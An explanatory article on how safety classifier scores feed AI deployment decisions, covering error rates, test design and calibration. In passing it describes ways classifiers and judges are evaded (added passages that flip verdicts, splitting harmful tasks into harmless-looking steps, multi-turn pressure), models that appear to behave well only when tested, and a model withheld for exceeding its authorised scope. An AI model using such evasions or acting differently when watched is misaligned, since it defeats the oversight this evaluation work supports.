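# Using safety classifier risk scores to decide whether an AI model may be deployed

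## What a safety classifier's risk score is and which decisions it gates

A safety classifier is an automated system that gives text, actions or a model's internal activity a risk score, with higher scores meaning greater risk. Developers of large AI models use safety classifiers to score a new model's answers in testing, the requests people send it after release, and the actions it takes on their behalf. They then use the scores to help make deployment decisions. A gate is a rule that permits a step towards deployment only if stated conditions hold. The candidate model is the model awaiting the decision, and a restriction is any limit on its deployment, from no release at all to a block on certain topics. Few people object when a developer keeps a restriction because the scores are high, but people disagree about whether low scores justify lifting one.

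### From score to action

Developers can submit text or an image to OpenAI's moderation service. For each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, the service returns a number between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. It also returns a flag for the item as a whole. OpenAI defines each number as the classifier's confidence that the item contains material of that category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

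Other classifiers score the severity of the content. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to return a score from 0 to 100, divided into five twenty-point bands from benign to extreme. If a classifier is almost certain that one message contains a mild insult but unsure whether another contains instructions for a weapon, a confidence score can rank the insult higher, while a severity score should favor the message about the weapon.

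Neither kind of number affects a decision until someone sets a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. Ding and colleagues propose thresholds of 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, so the strict and moderate platforms would block a message that scores 50 and the loose one would allow it. A threshold doesn't have to be in the middle of the scale. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that failed moderation for violence at 0.35. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, and warns that a policy built on particular scores may need adjusting because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. A score can safely be read as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning, for example,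 that about 10% of the cases scored 10% turn out to be harmful.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever the threshold, each case ends in one of four ways. The table gives invented counts for a classifier that screens 10,000 requests.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correctly passed) | 9,900 |
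| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier passes as safe, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1%. It depends on the traffic, not the classifier, but it largely determines how likely a flagged or passed request is to be harmful. Only 31% of the flagged requests in the table are harmful, although the classifier flags just 2% of the harmless ones. About 0.1% of the passed requests are harmful, but a figure that low doesn't by itself show that the classifier works, because a classifier that passed everything would reach the same 0.1% on traffic in which one request in a thousand is harmful.

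A classifier can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most harmful items. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a range of models as classifiers on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu then compared six general-purpose open models for use on a platform, using a weighted total of misses and false alarms at different base rates of harmful material. At a base rate of 1%, OLMo did best even when a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, because there was so little harmful material to miss. By Hu's formula, OLMo loses its lead once a miss counts roughly twenty times as much as a false alarm, and even that ratio is surely too low for the gravest harms.

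### Judge, safeguard classifier and monitor

The same software can play different roles in a deployment decision, and a low score is evidence about something different in each.

A judge scores a candidate model's outputs during testing. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, OpenAI assembled difficult conversations representative of hard cases in real use. Graders check the model's answers against OpenAI's policies, and the share of acceptable answers is the model's safe completion rate. A single low risk score is evidence about one output, while the rate is evidence about the model, though only on those prompts. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also ran the tests without the system-level safeguards, so the rate describes the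 model alone.

The rule for combining the scores also affects the result. In another of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that withstands 99% of independent attempts would withstand all 100 in a run only 37% of the time. A reader who sees only the 99% figure would get a poor idea of how the model fares against a persistent attacker.

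A safeguard classifier screens live requests and outputs and can block them. GPT-6 Astra runs behind several. As OpenAI describes the arrangement, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers read patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes and hold back the text until a separate check clears it. (OpenAI's name for all this is "misuse monitor", though it blocks as well as watches.)

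A low score from a safeguard classifier is evidence about a single request or answer, which is then allowed through. The decision to release the model rests instead on how well the classifier performs in tests. OpenAI's internal report on the safeguards informed its leadership's finding that they were sufficient for a public launch, and Anthropic likewise released Claude Fable 5 behind a classifier. In such cases, the developer claims that the safeguards will stop harmful material the model might otherwise produce. This claim about the model with its safeguards can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed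 95.3% of the benign ones. That is a miss rate of about 17% and a false-alarm rate of about 5% for the model and safeguards together, though the answers that got through may differ considerably in how dangerous they are.

A model can behave very differently with and without its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of OpenAI's next flagship, all built on the same saved version of the model but with different safeguards. When asked for help in evading biological screening, every variant with the full production safeguards refused, but an early variant with the system-level classifiers disabled rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Until then, a release decision that treated the product's refusals as the model's own would have relied entirely on a classifier without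 acknowledging it.

A monitor checks a model in use and raises alerts, for instance when an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may have transferred data that its user did not intend to share. A low score from a monitor is evidence about behaviour that is happening or has already happened. A month with few alerts is evidence about the model with its safeguards in place, as people actually used it that month. This evidence comes too late to justify the release, but it can help decide whether to lift the next restriction.

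### The restrictions at stake

Restrictions differ greatly in weight. OpenAI's recent practice supplies examples of most of them, here from the heaviest to the lightest:

- The developer releases nothing. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) relates, it fell short at staying within its authorised scope.
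- The model runs without internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting them off from the internet, according to Bloomberg.
- Only selected users get the model or its riskiest abilities. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a group of testers and then to defenders in an access programme, Daybreak Blue.
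- The model is public but certain topics are off limits. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that this hampers some legitimate research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Blocking probably harmless cases on purpose, so that fewer harmful ones get through, creates a safety margin.
- One account faces stricter treatment. OpenAI may add monitoring, apply a more restrictive blocking configuration, or suspend or ban the account.
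- One request meets an obstacle. The product may delay or withhold the answer, as OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains. Or it may use a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, high-risk requests to GPT-5.3-Codex go to the older GPT-5.2.

The least serious decisions on this list can be made from the score alone, without a person, but for the most serious ones the score is only one reason among several. When OpenAI publicly explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it discussed the model's conduct in general and cited no number.

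### Scores that gate a customer's access

OpenAI's checks on customer accounts show how scores on single requests can add up to a decision about access. With GPT-5, OpenAI began sorting requests into risk thresholds. The checks cover its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. If an organisation repeatedly hits high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Customers can make this less likely by attaching an anonymised identifier to each of their users. OpenAI can then delay one user's answers while it runs further checks, or block that user alone when it is highly confident of a violation. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block cannot be reversed.

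These rules were still on OpenAI's site in November 2026, with sample code for the much newer GPT-6.1 Terra, but they still refer to GPT-5, and the enforcement criteria they name are suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's more current rules for cybersecurity, *Cybersecurity checks*, apply to API models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. They name GPT-6 Cyber as one such model. An organisation can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold. If the organisation supplies user identifiers, OpenAI can instead suspend the individual user after human review and warnings. Here, the seven days are the length of the suspension, and a customer can appeal to end it sooner.

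The account-level checks still apply, since the GPT-6 Astra card describes account-level enforcement in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is less certain whether the seven-day countdown after a warning, which OpenAI's rules tie to GPT-5, works the same way for newer models. OpenAI also checks single requests, and the two levels overlap. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that an extra check could depend on recent activity in their account as well as on the request. OpenAI notes that such a check does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

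### What a gating question must name

"Did the model score low enough?" has no answer until it names the harm, the unit scored, the users and the access at stake.

In describing harm, OpenAI distinguishes between a novice who pursues a known pathogen and an expert who pursues a novel one. A classifier that reliably catches the novice's questions may miss the expert's, which can look like ordinary research. OpenAI also lists specific cyber disasters, such as a self-spreading attack on a widely deployed system.

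A classifier can score a prompt, a whole conversation or a long agent run of hundreds of steps. Some of the test sets that Hu combined label a user's prompt, while others label a prompt with its answer. OpenAI points out that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful workflow. Each request in that workflow may correctly receive a low score.

Which classifier decisions count as errors depends on who is using the model. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a software flaw is open to attack. Under Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Giving a working exploit to an anonymous user may count as a miss, while refusing the same exploit to a verified defender who needs it is a false alarm. OpenAI therefore gives vetted defenders fewer classifier-based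 refusals but still blocks malicious activity such as credential theft. The amount of proof to ask for also depends on the access being granted, because a developer can withdraw a permission from fifty approved organisations far more easily than from the public.

A usable question might therefore be whether verified defenders may use the candidate model to build exploits for flaws in their own software. The answer would depend on the safeguard classifier's miss rate on whole agent runs that end in an attack on someone else's system.

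### Why a low score needs more support than a high one

When a classifier flags an answer, someone can read it and decide whether the classifier was right, so even a classifier prone to false alarms can turn up a real finding. When the classifier flags nothing, there is no particular answer to check. Either the answers contained nothing harmful or the classifier was unable to detect it, and the score may be the same in both cases.

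Several categories in OpenAI's moderation service, including hate and harassment, work only for text. When a user submits an image without accompanying text, the service returns 0 in those categories, so a hateful poster and a photograph of a lake both score 0 for hate.

In general, a pass multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by the miss rate divided by the share of harmless cases that the classifier passes. For the invented classifier in the table, this factor is 0.10/0.98, so a pass cuts the odds roughly tenfold. For OLMo in Hu's comparison, it is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6, so a serious suspicion remains serious after a pass. For a hateful image in a text-only category, the factor is 1, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

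A good classifier can also return low scores because the candidate model behaved well only for the test. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Six days after publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A low score can count as a reason to lift a restriction only after someone has shown that the classifier flags known harmful cases of the same kind, in the same unit.

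## Measuring how often the classifier is wrong

To show that a classifier flags known harmful cases, someone has to collect the cases, decide which are harmful and count the classifier's mistakes. An error at any of these steps can make a poor classifier look good. *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". An eval is a test of a model, usually a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. When a judge scores the answers, its errors become part of the result.

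### Harmful, harmless and borderline cases

A tester needs harmful cases to measure the miss rate and harmless ones to measure the false-alarm rate. Harmful cases alone are not enough, because a classifier that flags everything never misses. For this reason, Hu balanced the two kinds in every part of the Safety-Flag benchmark. The proportions don't have to match those in live traffic, because neither rate depends on the base rate. This saves a lot of labour, since at a base rate of 1%, a tester who sampled traffic at random would have to label about 30,000 requests to find 300 harmful ones.

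The harmless set should include both ordinary requests and requests that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Testers pick the second kind because they are hard to classify, so the false-alarm rate on them is a poor guide to the rate on everyday traffic. It therefore makes sense to count the two kinds separately.

Borderline cases are those that the written policy doesn't settle. Some are requests that Anthropic describes as harmless in intent but with a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A tester can drop borderline cases, since nobody can say whether the classifier got them right. Hu did this with one source, ToxiGen, whose statements about social groups carry human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu labeled ratings of 1 and 2 "harmless" and ratings of 4 and 5 "harmful", and left out the items rated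 3. This gives clean labels, but the error rates then describe only the clear cases, and a classifier probably does worse on the others. A tester can instead keep the borderline cases as a third set and report how many the classifier flags, without counting either answer as an error. One of Anthropic's system cards takes a similar approach, with separate tests for violating requests, benign requests, harder versions of both, and ambiguous contexts.

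### Labels and disagreement

At least two people should label each case, without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's score. Anthropic recommends involving subject experts such as psychologists and biologists, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. These experts should also help define a good answer, which isn't always a refusal. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in crisis needs sympathy and a way to reach human help. If the labels treat every refusal as safe, a classifier that does the same will appear to make no mistakes on those responses.

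Labellers will disagree, and the tester should publish how often. Raw agreement can mislead when harmful cases are rare. Two people who each marked 5% of cases as harmful at random would still agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both had chosen "harmless". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

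If labellers agree on 90% of cases, kappa is 0.8 when each marks half of all cases as harmful, but slightly below zero when each marks only 5%.

Hu checked the Safety-Flag labels by having two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items, 25 from each of six sources. The models agreed with the benchmark's labels at kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. On the items from Aegis, one of the six sources, these kappas fell to 0.68 and 0.61, but the models agreed with each other at 0.91. Either some of the Aegis labels are wrong or the two models share an interpretation of the policy that the original labels don't follow. The check can't show which, because it included only 25 Aegis items and no human labellers.

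Wrong labels limit how low a measured error rate can go. If 2 of 100 cases labelled harmful are really harmless, a perfect classifier will appear to miss 2%, so that set can't be used to show a miss rate below 1%. A third person can correct labels by reviewing every case where the classifier and the label differ, but should also review a random sample of the cases where they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would favour the classifier, because cases where both are wrong would go uncorrected.

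### Keeping a test set untouched

Developers improve a classifier by rewriting its prompt, retraining it or moving its threshold, and they test it after each change. They need different cases to measure the final error rate. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on the same 100 harmful cases, and every version has a true miss rate of 3%. Any one version has about a 5% chance of catching all 100. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one version caught all 100, and the team would naturally choose that version and report no misses. Versions of one classifier tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but the reported miss rate will still tend to be too low. The team can avoid this by setting aside a second group of cases and testing on them only after the prompt and threshold are final.

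Test cases can also leak into training data. Kumari reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, also advises testers to prepare for contamination. Two of the four guards (models built specifically as safety classifiers) in Hu's study, WildGuard and Aegis, had training data that overlapped with the benchmark sources of the same names, so Hu reports the overlapping results separately. A similar leak occurs when one version of an attack goes into the development set and a light rewording goes into the test set, so an attack and all its rewordings belong on the same side of the split.

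### Adversarial cases and changed wording

People trying to get past a classifier will change their wording, so testing it on plainly worded cases won't show how well it handles such attempts. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording around a reply can affect a judge's verdict. The researchers took 600 replies from a public collection of attacks on language models, half of them harmful and half refusals. They placed fixed passages before or after the replies, six designed to make a harmful reply sound safe and three to make a refusal sound dangerous, and had eight judges score the replies with and without them. The replies stayed the same, so if a judge changed a correct verdict, the new verdict was an error. For most of the judges, the researchers also measured how often the verdict changed on identical text, to separate the effect of the added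 passages from random variation.

Most judges' verdicts barely changed. But GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when one particular passage was present, though it gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5% of unaltered replies. Llama Guard 4, the kind of classifier companies use in live products, reversed 12.3% with a different passage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never reversed more than 1.2%, which is within its random variation. The passage that worked best on GPT-4o-mini had much less effect on Llama Guard 4, and vice versa, so testers can't assume that adversarial cases that expose one classifier's errors will expose another's.

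Scoring the same text several times gives little protection against this kind of error. With the most effective passage added, 11.9% of the harmful replies got past Llama Guard 4 on all three attempts. A stricter grading prompt helped. The share of reversed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7% when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the usable harmful content.

The replies came from old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the exact rates may not hold for the judges and models of late 2026. The attack also used fixed sentences, not adapted to any particular judge, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

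A classifier's error rates also depend on how its instructions are written. Hu asked models to choose between (A) flag and (B) do not flag. On a set of described actions, some moral and some immoral, OLMo-2-7B missed about 80% of the immoral ones and falsely flagged 3% of the moral ones. After Hu swapped the two letters, it missed 2% and falsely flagged 73%. Rewording the policy usually changed the errors less. In 11 of 12 tests the model still tended towards the same kind of error, though Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one source dropped from 97% to 49%. An error rate therefore applies only to a model with the exact prompt tested, and a developer who edits the prompt has to measure again.

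Testers should report adversarial results separately from ordinary ones. An average of the two would depend mostly on how many adversarial cases the tester happened to include.

### Errors by topic and language

Safety-Flag takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing test sets. The table gives Hu's results for Gemma-2-9B, which came first in the main ranking, and for OLMo-2-7B. FA is the false-alarm rate.

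| Source | What the classifier judges | Gemma FA | Gemma misses | OLMo FA | OLMo misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A prompt with its answer, many kinds of harm | 36% | 13% | 7% | 94% |
| XSTest | Prompts, including harmless ones that look dangerous | 34% | 0% | 9% | 16% |
| Ethics | Descriptions of moral and immoral actions | 25% | 6% | 3% | 79% |
| WildGuard | Prompts, some of them adversarial | 25% | 12% | 6% | 31% |
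| Aegis | Prompts and exchanges | 30% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
| ToxiChat | Queries and dialogues | 7% | 13% | 2% | 66% |
| ToxiGen | Statements about social groups | 33% | 2% | 1% | 72% |

OLMo's miss rate is 54% overall but ranges from 16% to 94% across sources. A developer who tested it only on XSTest might think it usable, but would find it nearly worthless on BeaverTails. OLMo raises few false alarms except on Aegis. Some of the false alarms there may be labeling errors, since Aegis is the one source where both AI models disagreed with the labels.

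All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33% on the same items. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, compared with an average of 18% for the general-purpose models. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the guard missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, which has fourteen categories. WildGuard did much better, with 11% misses and 13% false alarms, though its training may have helped on one source. Before relying on a guard, a developer should check whether its policy covers the harms at stake in the decision.

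Every item in Safety-Flag is in English, so its error rates may not carry over to other languages. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found that AI agents completed harmful tasks at similar rates in all seven languages they tested, as Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*. They had expected differences because earlier research had bypassed safety measures by translating prompts into languages with little training data. They tested agents, not classifiers, so a developer still needs labelled cases in each language the product serves.

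### Harm that develops over a conversation

Anthropic's paper describes a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. A test made of single prompts can miss this because the candidate model is never asked the later questions, which it might answer harmfully. A classifier that scores each message separately may also find nothing to flag, as with a harmful workflow built from permissible requests.

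According to Kumari, Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the candidate model. If the candidate model answers inappropriately at any point, it fails the whole conversation. The simulation has to be realistic enough to limit evaluation awareness, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* raises as a concern.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations in tests of 15 models for the technology company Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the study also included, by Cisco's count, 1,456 conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time with single prompts and between 8% and 88% with conversations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The two tests also ranked the models differently. For three of Amazon's Nova models, single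 prompts succeeded more than three times as often as conversations, according to an article on longform.social. A developer who ran only one of the two tests would have judged some models too favorably and others too harshly. The EPFL team, which tested agents on 176 harmful tasks, found that splitting a task into innocent-looking steps roughly doubled the rate of harmful completions for some models.

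Part of such an increase may come simply from the model having more chances to fail, as it does when an attacker gets many attempts. If each answer had an independent 1% risk of being harmful, 6.8% of seven-answer conversations would contain at least one harmful answer. The design of *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, can help separate this effect from the effect of pressure. It runs 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), and for unsafe dialogues the judge records which turns were at fault. If the unsafe rate at seven turns is well above what we would expect from the one-turn rate, the pressure is probably making the model more likely to fail.

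False alarms accumulate in the same way. A classifier that flags 1% of harmless messages would flag about 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations if its errors were independent. Testers should therefore label whole conversations and report both error rates for each conversation length. They should also give the classifier the same amount of context during testing as it will have in the product.

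### What a clean result proves

Suppose a classifier catches every one of n harmful cases. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. A test of 300 cases with no misses therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is under 1%, and supporting a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses. One miss in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further misses, to bring it back under 1%.

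The same arithmetic applies to each topic. If the 300 cases cover ten topics equally, a clean result supports only an error rate under 10% for each topic. In Hu's table, Gemma's 0% miss rate on XSTest comes from 100 harmful prompts, so its true rate on such prompts could be close to 3%. Zhou and colleagues found that the passage that worked best on GPT-4o-mini reversed none of the model's 17 verdicts on malware and hacking, so the true reversal rate could be as high as about 16%.

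Near-copies of one attack don't count as independent cases. Suppose the 300 cases are really ten attacks, each in 30 slightly different wordings. If the classifier catches one wording because it recognizes the attack, it will probably catch the other 29, so those 29 add almost no information. In the extreme case where the wordings of each attack are either all caught or all missed, the tester effectively has ten cases, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

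Different wordings of the same attack usually give partly correlated results. Statisticians then estimate the effective number of cases as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of cases, m is the number of wordings per attack and r is the correlation between their results. With 30 wordings per attack and a correlation of 0.5, 300 cases give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%. A tester with a limited budget therefore learns more from a new attack than from another rewording of an old one. The bound still applies only to attacks like those in the sample, not to methods nobody has thought of yet.

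### Correcting for the judge's own errors

Once testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its count of harmful answers. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let t be the true share of harmful answers, m the judge's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The judge flags the harmful answers it doesn't miss, plus some of the harmless ones:

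flagged rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f = f + t(1 − m − f)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of a candidate model's answers, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The true rate of harmful answers is then 0.002/0.89, or about 0.22%, so more than four-fifths of the flags are false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is instead 0.8%, the true rate is 0.004/0.892, or about 0.45%. This change of 0.2 percentage points doubles the estimate. The miss rate matters much less here. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, raising the miss rate from 10% to 20% would move the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.25%.

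Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 0.8% from one of 1% takes a very large test. If a judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless answers, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At the upper end, the formula gives a negative rate of harm, which means that false alarms could account for every flag. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, a tester would need about 38,000 harmless answers.

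Having people read the flagged answers often takes less work than estimating the judge's false-alarm rate. A judge that flags 1.2% of 10,000 answers produces 120 flags. If the readers confirm 20 of them, the confirmed rate is 0.2%. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers, so dividing by 0.9 gives the same 0.22% as before. If the readers confirm 40, the result is about 0.44%. The tester still needs to know the miss rate, because the readers don't see the harmful answers that the judge missed.

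### Comparing two models

Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evals. The correction shows how misleading such a comparison can be. A judge can flag 1.2% of the answers from each of two models even though the second gives harmful answers twice as often. This happens if the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% on the first model's answers and 0.8% on the second's. A small difference in flagged rates can also hide a large relative difference in true rates. If the false-alarm rate is 0.8% for both models, flagged rates of 1.2% and 1.0% correspond to true rates of about 0.45% and 0.22%.

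A judge's error rates can differ between models because the models write differently. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the passage that worked best against the judge GPT-4o-mini reversed 39% of its correct verdicts on harmful replies from Vicuna-13B, but only 8% of those on replies from GPT-4. Kumari reports that Anthropic also warns that AI judges may favour longer answers or models from the same company. Testers should therefore have people label answers from each model and measure the judge's errors on each model separately.

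Small differences between models' flagged rates can also be due to chance. On 1,000 answers per model, rates of 1.2% and 1.0% mean 12 flags against 10, which is no evidence of a difference. Giving both models the same prompts helps, since the tester can then look at the prompts on which only one of them failed. Zhou and colleagues found that all eight of their judges agreed on only 55.5% of the unaltered replies, and that different judges picked different models as the safest. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the replies at random, six of the seven AI judges still picked the same model as safest in only 39% to 85% of the draws. Differences were hard to detect in their collection because the models' unsafe rates were all between 93% and 100%.

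According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. If a gate requires a candidate model to be safer than its predecessor, the developer should calculate the uncertainty in the difference between the two corrected rates. That calculation should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

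## Calibrating the score and choosing a threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful cases but flag more harmless ones. Some methods for choosing a threshold only require harmful cases to score higher than harmless ones. Others treat the score as the probability that a case is harmful, and they give the wrong threshold if the score doesn't match that probability.

### Ranking and probability

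A classifier ranks cases well if it usually gives harmful ones higher scores than harmless ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have one of 0.5.

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank requests by risk. If a developer squares every score from a well-calibrated classifier, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so the scores no longer match the observed frequencies, but the requests stay in the same order. A classifier that gives every request a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between requests.

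Scores that rank cases well don't need to be calibrated if the developer has labelled cases and can count the errors at each threshold. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *SIRF*, based on their work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform where a model sorts accounts into risky, borderline and harmless. The platform's priorities change often, and its staff need to move the threshold without retraining the model. The study's main measure is the share of risky accounts the model catches when at least 95% of the accounts it calls risky are risky. Recalibrating the scores cut the calibration error by a factor of three to six but left this share exactly the same. If recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, every threshold on the old scores has a matching threshold on the new ones that flags the same cases.

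*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, ranked prompts well but was badly calibrated. The researchers tested it on a set of prompts, half of which were attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions. Its AUROC was 0.968, but its scores were much too low. When the researchers took the scores at face value and passed every prompt that scored below 15%, attacks made up 47.8% of what passed, compared with 50% with no filter. When they instead chose a threshold using labelled cases, the guard passed 93.1% of the harmless prompts, and attacks made up 13.5% of what passed.

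A developer needs true probabilities to weigh the consequences of blocking a case against those of passing it, to combine the score with other evidence, or to estimate how much harm gets through without labelling the cases that passed.

Even a score that ranks cases well can be too coarse near the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Its scores were practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which left almost nothing in between for a threshold to separate. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful cases. Wu and colleagues avoid scores taken after written reasoning, partly because the reasoning influences the scores.

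### Checking and correcting calibration

To check calibration, a tester groups labelled cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that were harmful. The results form a reliability table, like the one below, which uses invented counts for 10,000 requests.

| Score band | Requests | Average score | Harmful | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0.2% | 90 | 1.0% | 0.8 points |
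| Middle | 800 | 30% | 160 | 20% | 10 points |
| High | 200 | 90% | 150 | 75% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the cases:

ECE = 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 15 = 1.8 percentage points

Requests in the low band are harmful five times as often as their scores imply, and that band holds 90 of the 400 harmful requests. The ECE is still only 1.8 points because it measures the gap in percentage points. A developer who planned to pass the low band would care much more about the ratio.

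Many studies calculate the ECE slightly differently, comparing the classifier's confidence in whichever answer it chose with how often that answer was right. This version can mislead too. In Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but also the highest miss rate. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. A tester should therefore calculate the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also counts the cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. It found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards tested but their confidence was less reliable.

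A developer can often correct poor calibration without retraining the classifier. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to labelled cases:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The developer chooses a and b so that the results match the labels as closely as possible. Temperature scaling is simpler because it uses a single number, the temperature. It converts the probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by the temperature, and converts the result back. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half, where it fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9 for Llama, and a temperature of 9 turns a confidence of 99.9% into about 68%. The models' decisions and error rates didn't change.

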